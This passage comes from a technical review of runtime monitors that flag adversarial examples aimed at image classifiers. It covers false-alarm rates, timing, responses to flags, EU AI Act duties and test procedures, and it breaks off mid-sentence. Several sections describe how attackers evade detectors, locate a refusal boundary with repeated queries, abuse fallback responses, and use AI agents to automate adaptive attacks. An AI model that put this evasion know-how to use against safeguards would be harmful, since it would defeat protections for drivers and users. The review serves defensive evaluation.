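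Consecutive camera frames are far from independent. Graffiti that makes the monitor flag a sign in one frame is still there in the next, 33 milliseconds later. Suppose each sign stays in view for 30 frames, so the car passes 3,600 signs an hour, and the monitor flags 1% of the signs in every frame and the rest in none. The false positive rate is still 1%, but the three-in-a-row rule now raises 36 false alarms an hour, one for each flagged sign, instead of the 0.1 it would raise if frames were independent.

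Real results lie between these extremes. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that false fire alarms fell from 52% to 4%, mainly because the system waited until a possible fire had lasted several frames, so many of the false detections must have been brief. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) found a much smaller benefit from using several frames in a monitor that predicts when a car's laser-scanner software has missed an object. At a threshold that caught 95% of the failures, the monitor raised false alarms on 81.8% of good frames with one frame and 75.9% with four.

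If the four frames had each given independent evidence of the same failure, the false alarm rate would be about 61% by the bell-curve estimate. The frames were half a second apart, so frames from a camera recording 30 frames per second would probably overlap even more. The software may also have missed certain objects in only one of the four frames, which could explain part of the shortfall.

Waiting for the third flag also delays the response to a real attack by at least 67 milliseconds. Misses are correlated, as false alarms are, so a patch that gets past the monitor in one frame will probably get past it in the next. Some cars also store a sign in memory after recognising it once, so a false sign may already be stored by the third flag.

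A monitor can accumulate evidence instead of counting flags, and limit the chance of any false alarm during a journey. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for systems that control machines, where the monitor looks for evidence that a learned safety condition no longer holds. The car's operator might allow a 5% chance of any false alarm in an hour. A fixed threshold on each frame would need a false positive rate of about one in 2.2 million to guarantee the same limit regardless of how the frames depend on one another.

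### Joining two detectors

A monitor with two detectors can raise an alarm when either flags a picture, or only when both do. Suppose each detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of clean pictures. The results depend on how often the two make the same mistakes:

| Rule | Attacks caught, if independent | Attacks caught, possible range | Clean pictures flagged, if independent | Clean pictures flagged, possible range |
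|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | – | 1% | – |
| Either flags | 99% | 90–100% | 1.99% | 1–2% |
| Both flag | 81% | 80–90% | 0.01% | 0–1% |

VoteAlign uses the "both" rule. Over ten rounds of training, requiring the linear formula to confirm each alarm cut false alarms by 61.9%, while the average number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066. The formula alone flags fewer than one clean picture in 1,000, so it would have removed more than 99.9% of the false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the other part's. The actual reduction was smaller because the two parts tend to flag the same clean pictures, which is unsurprising since both read activations from the same network.

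To compare the versions fairly, Wan and Yang also chose the best threshold for each one after the fact, allowing at most 30 false alarms per 100,000 clean pictures. The average number of missed attacks was then 3.0 for the averaged score alone, 1.7 for the combination and 0.9 for the linear formula alone. The differences are tiny, but they suggest that a single detector with a well-chosen threshold can match a combination.

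The choice of rule also determines which guarantees hold. Under "both", the monitor can't flag more clean images than either detector would alone, so a proven limit on one detector's false positive rate still applies. But a guarantee that one detector catches every attack within a budget no longer holds, because the other detector may not flag the attack. Under "either", that guarantee holds, and the false positive rate is at most the sum of the two detectors' rates. "Either" is the natural rule for adding stored regions to a detector, since lookup should add almost no false alarms.

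An attacker who knows the monitor has to get past both detectors under the "either" rule, but only one under the "both" rule. The "both" rule takes less time because the second detector runs only on pictures the first has flagged, whereas under "either" it runs on nearly all of them.

### How many clean pictures support a low rate

The sampling argument used earlier for adversarial regions also applies to false alarms. If *n* independent clean pictures cause no alarms, engineers can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. To show at that confidence level that the rate is below one in 100,000, they need about 300,000 clean pictures with no alarms. If there is one alarm, they need about 474,000 pictures, and if there are two, about 630,000.

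A monitor whose true rate is exactly one in 100,000 would pass the 300,000-picture test only 5% of the time. Even a monitor with a tenth of that rate would fail about a quarter of the time. Engineers who want to prove a low rate need either a monitor whose rate is well below the target or a much larger test.

With the 12,630 test images in the German road-sign set, engineers can at best establish a false-alarm rate as low as about one in 4,200, or 26 false alarms an hour. A camera records 300,000 frames in under three hours, but those frames are not independent. If each sign appears in 30 frames and engineers count only one of them, they need 300,000 signs, or about 83 hours of driving with a sign always in view.

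In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) report no false alarms in a far smaller test of 100 simulated drives under ordinary conditions. Their system, FAME, monitors a pedestrian detector. One of its rules is that the detector must detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang calculate a 95% upper limit of 3.6% for the true false-alarm rate and call this strong evidence of reliability, but a rate of 3.6% would mean a false alarm in about one ordinary drive out of 28.

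In another 100 drives, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule in 31, and FAME caught 29 of those failures. With so few failures, the true share that FAME catches could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. In both misses, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that error. None of the drives involved an attack, so the results don't show how well FAME handles adversarial examples.

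### Average time and worst-case time

A monitor can meet its time limit on average and still miss it on difficult pictures. Suppose a monitor runs a 2-millisecond check on every frame and sends the 5% with unclear results to a second check that takes 190 milliseconds, the average for the simpler detector of Zhang and colleagues on ImageNet pictures. The average time is 2 + 0.05 × 190 = 11.5 milliseconds, about a third of the 33 milliseconds available. But each frame that needs the second check takes 192 milliseconds and misses the deadline.

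A difficult frame can also delay the frames behind it. If one processor handles all frames in order, five more arrive while the slow check is running. Each then takes only 2 milliseconds to process, but all five have already missed their deadlines or soon will, so one difficult frame makes six results late. Difficult frames also tend to cluster, for the same reason that false alarms do, so several slow checks may run in a row.

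The 190 milliseconds is an average, and Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 73 milliseconds, so some pictures take much longer. An attacker can also design inputs to trigger the slow check.

The usual remedy is to stop the slow check after a set time, say 25 milliseconds, and decide without it. If the monitor then flags every unfinished picture, up to 5,400 frames an hour lose their labels, but if it accepts them, they go through without the slow check's protection. For uploads, the monitor can usually wait for the slow check to finish.

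An engineer also has to check what a published time includes. Krakover and colleagues averaged over batches, whereas Vashagh and Razavi-Far timed their response-profile detector on one image at a time, excluding the time to load it. Yatbaz and colleagues report 0.159 milliseconds for the last part of their monitor, but summarising the activations takes up to another millisecond, and collecting them takes more. FAME uses less than 0.1% of the processor time of the pedestrian detector it monitors, but this is a share of total work, so it does not limit the delay of any one alarm.

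### Running the monitor before, beside or after the classifier

Suppose the classifier takes 5 milliseconds and the monitor takes 20. If the monitor runs first, the label is ready after 25 milliseconds. The system can skip classification for flagged images, but this saves little time when the monitor flags few of them. The monitor also has to work from the image alone, because the classifier hasn't yet produced a label or activations.

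If the classifier and monitor run in parallel on separate processors, the result is ready after 20 milliseconds. On a shared processor they compete for processing time, so running them in parallel may save no time. The system can hold back the label until the monitor finishes, or release it after 5 milliseconds and cancel it later if necessary. Early release suits actions that the system can undo, such as braking a car, better than actions that are harder to reverse, such as opening a door for the wrong person.

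If the monitor runs after the classifier, the total is again 25 milliseconds, but the monitor can use the classifier's results. A lookup monitor can use the label to search fewer stored boxes, and an activation monitor can reuse numbers the classifier has already computed. This is why VoteAlign adds only 2.62 milliseconds per picture on a workstation graphics card. A monitor that reuses results often finishes earlier than one that starts first and computes everything itself.

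Adding processors lets the monitor check more frames per second, but each result takes just as long to arrive. For example, two processors that take turns can keep up with 30 frames a second using a 60-millisecond check, with each result still arriving 60 milliseconds after its frame.

The monitor can also skip frames. Checking only every tenth frame reduces both the work and the number of false alarms by 90%. An attack that lasts 30 frames is still checked three times, but one that lasts a single frame is missed nine times out of ten. Choosing frames by importance may work better. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases, so a flag is more likely to be correct. For a car, those might be the frames in which a new label would change its speed.

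### Two monitors in hardware

A monitor with its own circuit can respond within a fixed time, however busy the main processor is. TERMon, by Sateesan and Dushku, runs on its own circuit in a programmable chip. It checks eight numbers from each classification, such as the average brightness of the picture, the share of zeros in the first layer and the highest class probability. It stores each number's normal range for every label, and flags a picture if any number falls outside its range.

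They set the ranges on 50,000 clean photographs, dividing a total false positive rate of 1% equally among the 16 upper and lower limits. Each limit therefore excludes 0.0625% of clean pictures, or about three of the 5,000 in a typical class. Although so few pictures determine each limit, the measured false positive rate on 8,000 new pictures was 1.03%.

At this strict rate, TERMon flagged 16.1% of successful PGD attacks and 1.3% of successful FGSM attacks, the latter barely more than its rate for clean pictures, even though the attackers did not know about the monitor. Sateesan and Dushku designed it to detect damage to the classifier's stored weights and do not claim that it protects against adversarial examples. It flagged an average of 88.1% of pictures once weight damage had seriously reduced accuracy. The decision takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds, but the main processor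 first has to calculate the eight numbers.

Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, read the power use of the chip instead. The operator needs no access to the classifier's parameters or activations, so the method can work with a classifier that a supplier has locked. It works as follows:

1. A resistor in the power supply shows how much current the chip draws while it computes the classifier's last layer.
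2. A filter keeps only the part of the signal at the frequency of the chip's own activity.
3. The monitor calculates how closely the signal matches a stored recording of a clean input with the same label.
4. It flags the input if clean inputs would produce such a poor match less than once in 100,000 times, according to a standard statistical test.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two small chips, using handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken words. Across 318,400 clean and attacked inputs, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. They do not report how many inputs were clean. If half were clean and independent, the result would support a false alarm rate below about one in 53,000.

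The threshold of one in 100,000 doesn't prove a lower rate. It assumes that clean matches follow a bell curve, but Paul and Zuzak checked this with only about 100 recordings per class, too few to test the assumption so far from the curve's centre. Temperature changes and chip ageing can also alter the signal, so operators have to make new recordings from time to time.

The tests also included attackers who knew the threshold and shrank each change to the picture until the monitor stopped flagging it. In 500 runs per attack, the picture always went back to its correct label before it escaped detection. But these attackers only varied the size of the change. A stronger attacker would look for a picture whose last-layer activations match those of a clean picture from a different class, which might also make the power use look normal.

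When the classifier's own chip does the analysis, AdvScan gives a result after 2.6 milliseconds, including about 1 millisecond for the classification. If a second chip does the analysis, the total ranges from 12.6 to 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection between them. AdvScan can hold back the label until the check finishes, or release it at once and send any alarm later.

### The approaches compared

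The table lists the main approaches from fastest to slowest. The tests used different images, attacks and computers, so only large differences are meaningful. The hourly figures assume 30 frames a second and the same false positive rate on clean road signs as on the clean images in each monitor's own test. Where a cell gives only an AUC, the researchers did not set the threshold that would determine the false positive rate. The attack results apply only to the attacks in each test and do not measure coverage.

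| Approach | Clean pictures flagged | False alarms an hour | Attacks caught | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERMon by Sateesan and Dushku | 1.03% | 1,100 | 1.3% of FGSM, 16.1% of PGD | 15 ns, plus calculating the eight numbers |
| Trapdoors by Shan and colleagues, on road signs | 5% | 5,400 | 95.6–98.3%; an adaptive attack cut the basic version to 0% | One comparison of activations |
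| Second network by Vashagh and Razavi-Far | 5.1–5.6% | 5,500–6,000 | 38.8–46.9% of adaptive PGD | Up to 1.4 ms |
| VoteAlign by Wan and Yang | 0.027% | 29 | 99.5–100%, no adaptive attacks | 2.6 ms |
| AdvScan by Paul and Zuzak | None observed | Unknown | All but 40 | 2.6 ms, including classification |
| Lookup in 10,000 stored boxes | Almost none expected | Almost none expected | Near-copies of known attacks only | About 3 ms (calculated) |
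| Query sequences by Lee and colleagues | No clean sequences | Unsuited to a moving camera | All 200 attack sequences; no attacks prepared in private | 2–5 ms |
| CLIP phrases by Krakover and colleagues | Not set | Not set | AUC 62.8–99.8% | 9.1 ms in batches |
| JPEG comparison by Kantaros and colleagues, small photographs | Not set | Not set | AUC 76.9–94.2% | 18.7 ms |
| Response profile by Vashagh and Razavi-Far | 5% | 5,400 | 92.9% of PGD, fewer if the attacker knows the detector | 29–30 ms |
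| Distance to a label change by Zhang and colleagues, small photographs, budget 0.1 | 29.5% | 31,900 | 100%, including adaptive attacks | 71 ms |
| TaintRadar by Li and colleagues, digital patches | 6.3% | 6,800 | 91.5–99.7%; weak on small signs | 79 ms |
| Randomised smoothing, small photographs, budget 0.1 | 60.2% | 65,000 | 53% | 437 ms |

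## What to do with a flagged image

Attacks are rare, so most flags are false alarms, and the operator needs a response that does little harm when the monitor is wrong. Zhang and colleagues name one fallback for each setting: human review for content moderation, an extra proof of identity for face recognition, and a safe stop for driving. Operators also have cheaper options. The options below are in approximate order of cost, and their delays and costs are rough estimates.

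| Response | What it needs | Delay | Cost of a false alarm | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the image only | Storage | None | Almost none | Any setting, while trying out a monitor |
| Ask for another image | A camera the operator controls | 33 ms on the road, a second or two at a door | One more picture | Driving, face recognition |
| Withhold the label | A system that can carry on without it | None | One missing label | Driving, if other frames or data can fill the gap |
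| Use a second model or sensor | A source that the same attack doesn't fool | Milliseconds | Extra computation | Driving |
| Ask for another proof of identity | A card, PIN or phone | Several seconds | A mild nuisance | Face recognition |
| Send to human review | Trained staff | Minutes to hours | Staff time and a delayed post | Content moderation |
| Slow or stop the vehicle | Room to brake | One to five seconds | Delay, and a risk of being hit from behind | Driving |
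| Limit or suspend the account | Accounts, and several flags for each | Days, if the user has to appeal | A locked-out customer | Content moderation |

### Choosing a response

Logging flagged images lets an operator count a new monitor's false alarms before connecting it to any other system, though logging alone protects nobody. At a 1% false positive rate, the images falsely flagged in an hour of driving take up only 3.3 megabytes.

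Getting another image helps when the problem affects only one picture, such as a reflection or a digital change to a single frame. A sticker on a sign, however, will still be there in the next frame. On a website, asking the user for another image is almost useless because an attacker would choose that one too.

Withholding the label is safe only if the system has something else to act on. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) point out in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that a car that discards an attacked stop sign won't stop where it should. Stopping whenever a sign is flagged is also dangerous, because the attacked sign might have been a speed limit sign.

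A second source can replace the classifier's output for a flagged image if the attack doesn't fool that source too. Another classifier that uses the same image is a weak check, since attacks that fool one network often fool others. A digital map of speed limits doesn't depend on the image, though it may lack temporary signs.

In face recognition, asking for an extra proof of identity when an image is flagged causes little inconvenience. If 5,000 people use a door each day and the monitor flags 1% of them, about 50 have to type a PIN. An attacker with an altered face would need the PIN as well.

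Human reviewers are good at catching errors caused by small pixel changes, because they can still see what the picture shows, but their time is limited. If a service receives a million pictures a day and the monitor flags 1% of them, spending 30 seconds on each flagged picture takes 83 hours a day, the work of ten to eleven full-time staff.

Slowing a car takes much less time than stopping it. A car braking gently at 3 metres per second squared takes 4.6 seconds and 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but less than a second to slow to 40 km/h. The car could slow at the first flag, compare later frames with the map, and stop only if the danger remains.

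An operator should not suspend an account over one flag. If each clean picture has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, 63% of honest users who upload 100 pictures will get at least one flag, 8% will get at least three and 0.3% will get at least five. Someone with a grainy camera could easily get more. A suspicious sequence of near-identical queries is better evidence of an attack than a few separate flags.

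### Recovering the original label

The system can try to work out what the label was before the attack instead of refusing to answer. Morimoto and colleagues do this by attacking the flagged image again. Their program changes the image in the direction that most reduces the classifier's confidence in its current label until the label changes, then returns the new label.

In the two-pixel example, very slightly darkening both pixels of the attacked stop sign (0.45, 0.58) moves it back across the dividing line, and the program returns "stop". The method works when the picture lies just past the boundary of its original class, so that the nearest different label is the right one.

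Morimoto and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, including two black-box methods, on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and ImageNet, with 1,000 successful attacks for each combination. When the attacker would accept any wrong label, the method recovered the correct label in 91% to 100% of cases.

Most of these pictures were extremely close to a boundary. FGSM attacks moved the small photographs an average Euclidean distance of 1.14, but the second attack had to move them only 0.003 to 0.006 on average to change the label again. An attacker who keeps going after the label changes could leave the picture much further past the boundary, where Morimoto and colleagues expect recovery to be harder.

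Recovery also becomes harder when the attacker chooses a label that the classifier considered unlikely:

| Attacker's chosen label | Recovered after FGSM | Recovered after four other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked second on the clean picture | 91.5–99.0% | 72.8–99.9% |
| Ranked fifth on the clean picture | 12.2–17.2% | 51.7–94.8% |

The failures happen partly because another class lies between the attacker's label and the original one. Speed-limit signs might cause this problem on the road. If an attacker turns "stop" into "speed limit 30", the easiest way out of that label may lead to "speed limit 50" rather than back to "stop".

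False alarms cause a more serious problem. The program always changes the label, so if the monitor flags a clean picture that the classifier got right, recovery makes the label wrong. Morimoto and colleagues combined their method with A²D, a detector that measures how hard it is to change a picture's label. Accuracy on clean pictures was between 82.7% and 96.4%, exactly the share that A²D did not flag. In the traffic-sign example, recovery would mean that most false alarms give the car a wrong label instead of no label.

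A recovered label is safer as a second opinion than as a replacement for the classifier's label. If the classifier returns "speed limit 80" and recovery gives "speed limit 30", the car could keep to the lower limit until better evidence is available.

### Correcting the network inside one region

A monitor that stores known adversarial regions could correct the classifier's errors there. It would keep the source picture's label with each region and return that label whenever an image matches. This is an inference from the research on adversarial regions, and the method would miss new photographs just as lookup does.

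Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, build the correction into the network instead. Their method, REASSURE, works on networks that use ReLU, the function that turns negative sums into zero:

1. It runs a misclassified picture through the network and records which neurons have positive sums. As long as this on-off pattern stays the same, the network is linear. Each neuron's state gives one linear inequality, and the pictures that satisfy them all form the linear region *A*.
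2. It uses linear programming to find a correction *p*(*x*) = *cx* + *d* that gives the right label throughout *A*. Among the possible corrections, it chooses one whose largest value in *A* is as small as possible.
3. It builds a small "support network" *g*, which outputs 1 inside *A* and drops to 0 a short distance outside.
4. It combines *p* and *g* into a patch *h* and adds the patch to the original scores:

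$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(p(x) + K g(x) - K\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-p(x) + K g(x) - K\big)$$

Here *K* is at least as large as the largest possible correction for any picture. Inside *A*, *g* is 1, so the *K* terms cancel and *h* equals *p*. Where *g* is 0, neither bracket can be positive, so *h* is 0 and the scores don't change.

Suppose a picture has one pixel, with brightness *x* between 0 and 1, and the network calculates the score for "speed limit 30" minus the score for "stop" as ReLU(*x* − 0.6) − 0.1. Every picture brighter than 0.6 should get the label "stop", but the network labels those brighter than 0.7 "speed limit 30". At *x* = 0.8, for example, the difference is 0.1 in favor of "speed limit 30".

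The only neuron is on when *x* exceeds 0.6, so *A* runs from 0.6 to 1. One suitable correction is *p*(*x*) = −0.75(*x* − 0.6). At *x* = 0.8 it subtracts 0.15, so "stop" now leads by 0.05. If *g* falls to zero at *x* = 0.5, the output for darker inputs doesn't change. The smallest correction leaves an exact tie at *x* = 1, so an engineer would want a slightly larger one.

Fu and Li proved that if *g* drops steeply enough, linear regions that don't touch *A* keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring regions that were correct stay correct. They don't show how to calculate the required steepness. Engineers running a monitor with stored regions would therefore have to recompute only those near the patch.

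Fu and Li compared REASSURE with retraining on the original data plus the mistakes, fine-tuning on the mistakes, and PRDNN, an earlier repair method with a guarantee. The table gives accuracy after the largest repair in each test.

| Test | Repairs | Before | REASSURE | Retraining | Fine-tuning | PRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 pictures | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 81.9% | 96.1% |
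| Aircraft collision avoidance | 87 linear regions | 97.9% | 97.8% | – | – | 85.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, ten classes | 50 pictures | 83.1% | 81.3% | 82.1% | 66.9% | 68.9% |

REASSURE corrected every listed mistake, while retraining corrected only 96% of those on ImageNet. On digits, test accuracy rose by one percentage point, but the 100 repaired pictures came from the test set of 10,000 and account for the whole gain. The patches did little harm elsewhere, but they don't seem to have fixed many other mistakes.

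On ImageNet, Fu and Li patched one of the network's last layers instead of starting from the pixels. Each repair added about 500,000 parameters, a thousandth of what a patch starting from the pixels would have needed. Patching a late layer also removed the guarantee that the repair won't change the scores of a picture with very different pixels, because different pictures can produce similar activations in that layer.

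The repaired inputs were ordinary mistakes and naturally difficult photographs, not attacks. A patch would probably have little effect against an attacker, who could look for another adversarial example just outside the corrected region.

### Handing control to a trusted fallback

If the system can't recover a reliable label, it needs a way to act safely without one. One design for this is run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches an untrusted controller, such as one that uses a neural network, and hands control to a simple, verified fallback when danger approaches. Engineers have to verify the fallback and the rule for switching, but not the network.

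The monitor must switch to the fallback early enough for it to succeed. If a car needs 32 metres to stop, braking 20 metres before a junction is too late. At 50 km/h, a monitor that takes 79 milliseconds to detect a problem, as TaintRadar does, adds about a metre to the stopping distance.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines what happens if an attacker corrupts the monitor's own measurements. It considers a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells and the monitor relies partly on data from phones. Al-Eryani assumes that the monitor leaves the controller alone until the system crosses a set limit.

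Al-Eryani proved that, with noise-free measurements and an instant switch, the fallback guarantees safety against an attacker who controls *q* measurement channels if and only if the monitor could work out the system's state after losing any 2*q* channels.

An example with speed sensors shows why the number doubles. If two sensors report 30 km/h and a third reports 90, and at most one is corrupted, the true speed must be 30. With only two sensors, one reporting 30 and the other 90, the monitor can't tell which is corrupted. Tolerating one corrupted sensor therefore requires three sensors, and tolerating two requires five.

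A monitor may need less than the full state, because it only has to determine whether the system is safe. In Al-Eryani's six-cell example, the network could tolerate one corrupted channel if safety depended on every cell, but three if safety depended only on the total load.

Al-Eryani also simulated an attack that exceeded the limit. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never switched, and the load reached 52.9 times the safe limit. Another monitor switched as soon as any explanation consistent with the measurements was too close to danger, and it kept the load below 58% of the limit.

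An attacker who can push the system to the switching point can still trigger the cautious monitor's fallback at will. Trusted measurements make it harder to give the monitor false information about the state, but they don't stop the attacker from triggering the fallback. In the six-cell example, the monitor could tolerate corruption of all six phone-based channels because it also had three counters inside the base stations that phones could not influence.

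The theorem doesn't cover image classifiers, but the problem is similar when a car's monitor and classifier use the same camera. A sticker can affect both, and digitally signing the camera's data won't help, because the camera has accurately recorded a real sticker. A map, a radar or a wheel-speed sensor gives the monitor information that the sticker can't change.

### How attackers can exploit the response

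Triggering a monitor is often easier than fooling a classifier, because the image only has to look suspicious. One patch detector for robots, described earlier, flagged every patch of random noise in its test. If cars stopped at every such flag, someone could block a road with a printed sheet of noise.

Other responses are open to similar abuse. An attacker could upload 100,000 suspicious pictures and create 833 hours of work for reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each. An attacker could also slightly alter a popular picture so that honest users who share it are flagged repeatedly and lose their accounts. If a door system locks an account after several flags, an attacker could enter a colleague's staff number and show altered photographs until the colleague is locked out.

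Operators can limit the damage by choosing mild, temporary responses. A car can slow for a few seconds, and a door can ask for a PIN instead of locking the account. A website can cap how many pictures from one account enter the review queue and have a person check the evidence before suspending the account. If many cars flag images of the same sign, the operator can send someone to inspect it.

A visible refusal also gives the attacker information. Suppose a website accepts a clean picture but refuses an attacked version of it. The attacker can submit the picture halfway between them, then keep halving the distance between the nearest accepted and refused versions. If the website switches from accepting to refusing at only one point between the original two pictures, ten queries locate that point to within about a thousandth of the distance between them. The attacker can then try different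 attacks and keep one that fools the classifier without crossing that point.

A website can make it harder for an attacker to learn which images are flagged by accepting every upload with the same message and holding the suspicious ones for review. It can also check for sequences of similar queries. A system that controls a door can't hide its decision so easily, because the attacker can see whether the door opens. Secrecy also hurts honest users, who can't correct a mistake if they don't know that the monitor made one.

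### What the EU AI Act requires

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act makes some of its principles legally binding for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 of the Act requires these systems' security measures to include, "where appropriate", ways to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including adversarial examples (European Commission, *Article 15*).

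The article also allows backup or fail-safe plans as a way to make a system robust. It doesn't require a runtime monitor or set a minimum detection rate. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions and use measures that suit the risks. A monitor with a tested fallback could therefore help a provider comply, but it would not be enough on its own.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, days before the original deadline of 2 August for many high-risk systems. The new dates are:

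- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain systems in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

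Article 15 of the EU AI Act may not directly cover any of the three settings discussed here. The Act lists motor-vehicle approval laws in Section B of *Annex I* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies only a few of the Act's provisions to products covered by that section. Article 15 is not one of them, so any duty on carmakers to detect attacks would have to come from vehicle rules or other laws.

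Annex III, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, counts face recognition as high-risk when it is used for remote biometric identification, but excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. This exclusion would normally cover a door that compares a visitor's face with the photograph on their pass, but it would not cover a camera that identifies passers-by from a database. Content moderation is not an Annex III category, so an ordinary upload filter would also usually fall outside Article 15.

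## Testing the monitor and keeping it valid

A monitor's designers usually run its first tests, and later tests by other researchers have often given much worse results. An operator should therefore test a monitor before relying on it and again after every change to the monitor or the classifier.

### A test procedure

1. Fix the attacker and the budget. Write down what the attacker knows, which norm limits the changes and how large they can be. Then freeze the monitor, including its threshold.
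2. Attack the classifier without the monitor, starting from pictures that it labels correctly. Count how many attacks change the label, and check that each one stays within the budget.
3. Run the monitor on clean pictures and successful attacks that played no part in building it, including kinds of attack that it has never met.
4. Repeat the test with an adaptive attacker.
5. Report the share of all attempts that beat both the classifier and the monitor.

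The monitor has to be frozen before anyone designs an adaptive attack, because such an attack is designed against a completed defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that if the designers change the defence afterwards, the attacker must be allowed to adapt to the new version. Otherwise the designers could patch each weakness as it appears and never face an attack on the final version.

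Step 3 needs clean images as well as adversarial ones. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-examined AmI, a detector from 2018, and found that its original test set contained only adversarial examples, so it could not reveal false alarms. Keeping the test data separate also matters. Ferreira and colleagues did this for all 79 of their test sets and concluded that the three monitors they tried were no more accurate than raising alarms at random.

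For step 5, suppose a share *a* of attempts fools the classifier and the monitor's true positive rate on those is *t*. The share that beats both is

$$a\,(1-t)$$

If an ordinary attack fools the classifier in 95% of attempts and the monitor catches 90% of those, 9.5% of attempts beat both. An adaptive attacker must also fool the monitor, so perhaps only 70% of attempts change the label. If the monitor catches 40% of those, 42% of attempts beat both. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) defines its results this way, counting only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

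An operator can also use the combined figure to compare the benefit of a better monitor with that of a better classifier. If the classifier resists 90% of attempts and the monitor catches half of the successful ones, 5% of attempts get through. That is lower than the 9.5% in the first example, even though this monitor has a far lower true positive rate.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far followed most of this procedure when they tested the second network. They attacked each detector directly, included attacks it had not been trained on, and confirmed that every change stayed within the budget. Between 96.4% and nearly 100% of attempts fooled the classifier. On CIFAR-10, about 57% of the successful maximum-change attacks also got past the second network, so roughly 55% to 57% of attempts got past both networks.

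A tester with several attack programs should count the pictures on which at least one program succeeds. If two programs each fool the system on 30 of 100 pictures, and 10 of those pictures are the same for both, the average success rate is 30%, but an attacker with both programs succeeds on 50%.

### What independent tests have found

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Six did significantly worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. None withstood an attacker who knew about the detector. Five made the classifier no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

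Two of the detectors used networks trained to separate clean images from attacked ones. On handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about them, but an attacker who did know got past them every time with changes only about 10% larger. On small photographs, they could reach a true positive rate of 70% only with a false positive rate of 40%.

The hardest detector to evade switched off parts of the classifier at random and measured how much the classifier's answer varied. On small photographs, evading it took changes about five times as large as those needed to fool the classifier alone, but people still could not see them. Keeping the network secret helped little, since attacks built on a similar network evaded this detector 90% of the time on images of digits.

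Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers use strong attacks, test on more than handwritten digits and report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attackers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

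The defences improved much less. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen from leading conferences, including some detectors, and defeated them all, usually with simpler attacks than the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack made for an older defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a similar result from 2018, when researchers defeated seven of nine defences accepted at a single conference.

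Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis has shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective. They also tried to run the public code for 211 papers on defences and succeeded for only 46. Most of the failures were due to outdated software and missing instructions. An operator who wants to test a published detector may therefore have to rebuild it first.

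AI agents can now partly automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had argued was impossible because each defence needs its own attack. In the conference version of the paper by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of a set that experts had rewritten as simple exercises. Those agents used models that are now well out of date, and current ones would probably break more. Running an agent against the monitor is therefore a first test that takes little effort, though an agent's failure to break the monitor would be weak evidence that the monitor is sound.

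### What a strong detector would imply

An operator can also judge a claimed detection rate without running any attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a strong detector could use it to build a strong classifier. If the claimed rate implies a classifier far better than any that exists, the operator has reason to doubt it.

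The theorem concerns a classifier and monitor that together handle a clean picture robustly at a budget ε. They must label the clean picture correctly without flagging it, and must either flag or correctly label every altered version within ε. From this pair, Tramèr builds a classifier that never refuses to answer:

1. Run the pair on the incoming picture. If the monitor doesn't flag it, return the label.
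2. If the monitor does flag it, search everything within ε/2 of the picture for one that the monitor accepts, and return the label of that one.

The new classifier is right on every altered version within ε/2. Suppose a picture of a stop sign has a single pixel with value 100, and the pair is robust at a budget of 8. An attacker with half that budget changes the value to 104, and the monitor flags it. The new classifier then searches from 100 to 108. It must find an accepted picture, because the clean one is in that range. It may find a different accepted picture first, but every value in the range is within 8 of the clean picture, so any accepted picture there gets the label "stop".

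In general, if *x* is the clean picture, *x̂* the attacked one and *x*′ the one that the search finds,

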